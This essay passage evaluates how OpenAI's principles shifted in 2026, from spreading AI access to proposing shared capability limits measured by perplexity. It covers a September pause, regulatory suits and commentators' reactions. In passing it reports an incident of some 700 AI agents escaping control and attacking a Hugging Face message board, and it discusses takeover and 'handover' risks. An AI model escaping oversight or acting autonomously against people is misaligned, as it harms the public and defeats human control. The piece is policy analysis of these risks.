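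The pause is probably the best evidence that Altman meant it when he said he expected OpenAI to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". OpenAI seems to have paused alone in September, which he had not clearly promised and which could put it at a disadvantage that a joint pause would not. The size of the sacrifice depends on how long the pause lasted and what rivals did meanwhile. A laboratory could lose its lead during a three-month pause, but a week would only be an inconvenience.

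The report card is sceptical about Christiano's appointment, which also came in September. It says the timing, in the middle of an uproar over safety, made the appointment look "more like a PR move" than like good governance. The timing does suggest that OpenAI was under pressure. However, the agreement required only a director who was not on the company's board, and OpenAI could have chosen another banker. Instead it chose a man whom TechCrunch, in a headline the report card links to, called a "prominent AI doomer". That was a risky choice if OpenAI wanted only good publicity, because he could later resign in protest.

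OpenAI also wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking for stronger rules under SB 53, including shutdown controls and independent audits. The report card objects that OpenAI's own reforms remained voluntary in the meantime. That is true, but asking a legislature to bind the company is close to what Altman had recommended under democratization, and audits would be expensive and possibly embarrassing. The request is better evidence for the first principle than anything in the June agenda, though it came only after the break-in, as did OpenAI's disclosure of several other safety incidents in September. Mowshowitz (2026) added in *AI #197*, a newsletter of 3 December, that the company had agreed to at least some form of embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who assess its models from inside the company.

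On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards. California's attorney general had been investigating the Hugging Face attack since early September, and on 16 November the state sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the central allegation was that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

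Altman's April post could help either side in that argument. OpenAI could point to it as a public warning that AI's behavior was becoming difficult to predict, which makes it harder to say that anyone should have foreseen this attack. California could answer that OpenAI only had to foresee that capable agents might do something unexpected, not the specific message board or the 700 agents, and that its chief executive had given that warning in writing three months earlier. California's argument seems better, because being unable to predict when agents will misbehave is a reason to put safeguards in place beforehand.

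### From wider access to limits on capability

Altman's April post was mainly about who would hold power over AI, and he still framed the issue that way in his many public comments in August. *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026) drew on extensive interviews with TIME in which the company's leaders set out their vision, and Altman also appeared on David Senra's podcast. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports his warning that a handful of companies or people could control AI while everyone else loses their voice. He told Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future" and that "society and the model will evolve together".

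This repeats April's defence of iterative deployment almost word for word. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reported that Altman was also concerned about AI acting autonomously and possibly escaping human control. The attack on Hugging Face a month earlier had made the subject hard to avoid. TechRadar also reported a belief that his remarks about powerful companies were aimed at Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Within three weeks, however, Altman was supporting one of Amodei's main proposals.

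*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 9 September 2026) described how far the company's tone had moved. A few days later, Altman and Musk both supported Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Altman also told the United Nations Security Council that month that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. By 4 November he was using the slogan "people should always be in control of the future" (Free Press Journal, *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*).

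OpenAI turned the slogan into a proposal on 30 November, when Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles for all frontier laboratories. The first was "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second was that a laboratory should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each new capability threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it and have people lose control of their future.

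The change since April is considerable:

| | *Our principles*, April | *People must remain in control of the future*, November |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | A few companies control superintelligence | People lose control of the future to superintelligence |
| Main remedy | Put general AI in as many hands as possible | Limit how far AI's capability exceeds people's |
| When to hold back | In periods when serious problems need joint work | At every threshold, until a laboratory shows its safeguards are sufficient |
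| Competition | Not mentioned | Drives progress and helps prevent concentrated power |

The argument for the new remedy is also different. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the key step, that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". For example, a finance minister might have a perfectly loyal adviser who understands economics so much better that the minister can't follow any of the adviser's reasons. The minister can no longer tell a good recommendation from a bad one, and eventually approves them all. Giving every citizen such an adviser, as the April post would suggest, spreads this problem to more people instead of solving it.

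This is close to Mowshowitz's objection in April to giving everyone a superintelligence. Seven months later, OpenAI had in effect conceded much of it.

### Perplexity as a measure

OpenAI proposed perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure for a limit. It called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki had argued for perplexity the week before, and *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) presented it as a possible way to coordinate a slowdown.

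A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If the model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, which means its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, and laboratories can compare scores if they all use the same text and allow for the different ways their models divide it up.

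Under a shared standard, laboratories might agree not to train a model below a certain perplexity until they had shown that they could monitor it. OpenAI suggested that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. One difficulty is that perplexity describes a base model, the version that exists before further training teaches it to reason, use tools and act as an agent. That training can make a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a laboratory could respect the limit and still build something much more dangerous.

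*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus also doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure, but thought it much better than compute. Laboratories keep learning to get more from the same chips, and a cap on compute would not account for that progress.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores with the proposal and acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress. Kokotajlo, one of the twelve former employees who had signed the 2025 court brief, thanked him and said it was more than Anthropic had shared. His praise is some evidence in OpenAI's favor, since he had gone to court over the company's structure. OpenAI had disclosed information that a purely commercial company would keep private, to make a safety rule possible.

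### Did OpenAI explain the change?

In November OpenAI partly kept Altman's promise to explain when, how and why its principles change. It published the new position openly, on a known date, and gave its reasons. The September escape and pause also gave readers some idea of what had made the company more cautious.

OpenAI did less well at explaining how the principles had changed. It opens the statement with its "core belief" that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and that people should remain in control of the future. It says this belief is the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. This makes the position sound long settled, but the five principles Altman listed in April did not include a ceiling on capability, and neither did the text beneath them. The opening explains the belief but not how it relates to those five principles.

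OpenAI could reply that nothing needed explaining. The November statement proposes standards that every laboratory would share, which is not obviously a change to OpenAI's own operating principles. Altman had also given fair warning with his example of giving up some empowerment for more resilience, and limits on superintelligence might be that trade.

The second point isn't quite right. In April the trade meant restricting what users could do with AI for a period. The November limits would restrict what OpenAI builds, and could last as long as people remain less capable than machines. OpenAI doesn't describe them as a trade either, since it says they serve empowerment. Altman would have kept the promise in full if he had written one paragraph saying which of the April principles the company now understood differently, and why. He had little to lose by doing so, and the reasons were creditable.

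### How commentators received the November statement

The most common reaction in the press was that Altman was asking someone else to stop him. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) jokes about the chief executive of a leading AI laboratory worrying about the pace of AI: "if only there was someone who could do something about it". The answer to this is that if OpenAI stopped by itself, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese companies would carry on, and the least cautious laboratory might end up in front. OpenAI gives this as its reason for wanting shared rules.

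But Landymore's article also makes a comparison with Anthropic that is harder to answer. Hours before OpenAI published its statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. He admitted that 14 days was much shorter than the 60 he had called for. Both steps are small, but they are specific, and Anthropic committed to them without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI could point to its September pause, but on 30 November it offered no new limit on itself.

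Constantin also pointed out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to those that didn't. Altman's April forecast of a pause had much the same gaps.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, concluded that the statement was "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Whether he is right depends on who decides when a limit may rise. If laboratories can raise it whenever they feel more confident in their safeguards, it will rarely stop anyone, because a company that wants to train a larger model will usually feel confident enough. If a regulator decides and can refuse, the limit still constrains laboratories, just as a speed limit constrains drivers even though the council can change it. OpenAI wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human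 intelligence, which points to a regulator rather than the laboratories. It did not propose an institution to make that decision, although it had described one in June.

Mowshowitz was the most favorable of these commentators but the least reassured. He called the post "excellent" because OpenAI had rejected "handover", his term for letting AIs take charge of the future. But he objected that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan". He expects strong pressure to hand over decisions to superintelligence once it exists, and he considers all the alternatives he knows of either worse or too unstable to last. The next day, in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that most AI companies know handover is unwanted, have no better solution, and are left "speaking about doing something democratic" in the hope of working it out later. The only plan he considers less bad is not to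 build superintelligence at all.

OpenAI's proposal is partly an answer to him. If laboratories stopped at a level of AI that people could still understand and monitor, the pressure to hand over control would be weaker, because people could still check the AI's advice. But the limit would have to hold against companies and governments that would gain a great deal by breaking it. His remark about democracy applies to OpenAI too. In April Altman left the key decisions about AI to democratic processes that he didn't describe, and in November he and Brockman left the most important one, how far AI should surpass people, to "society".
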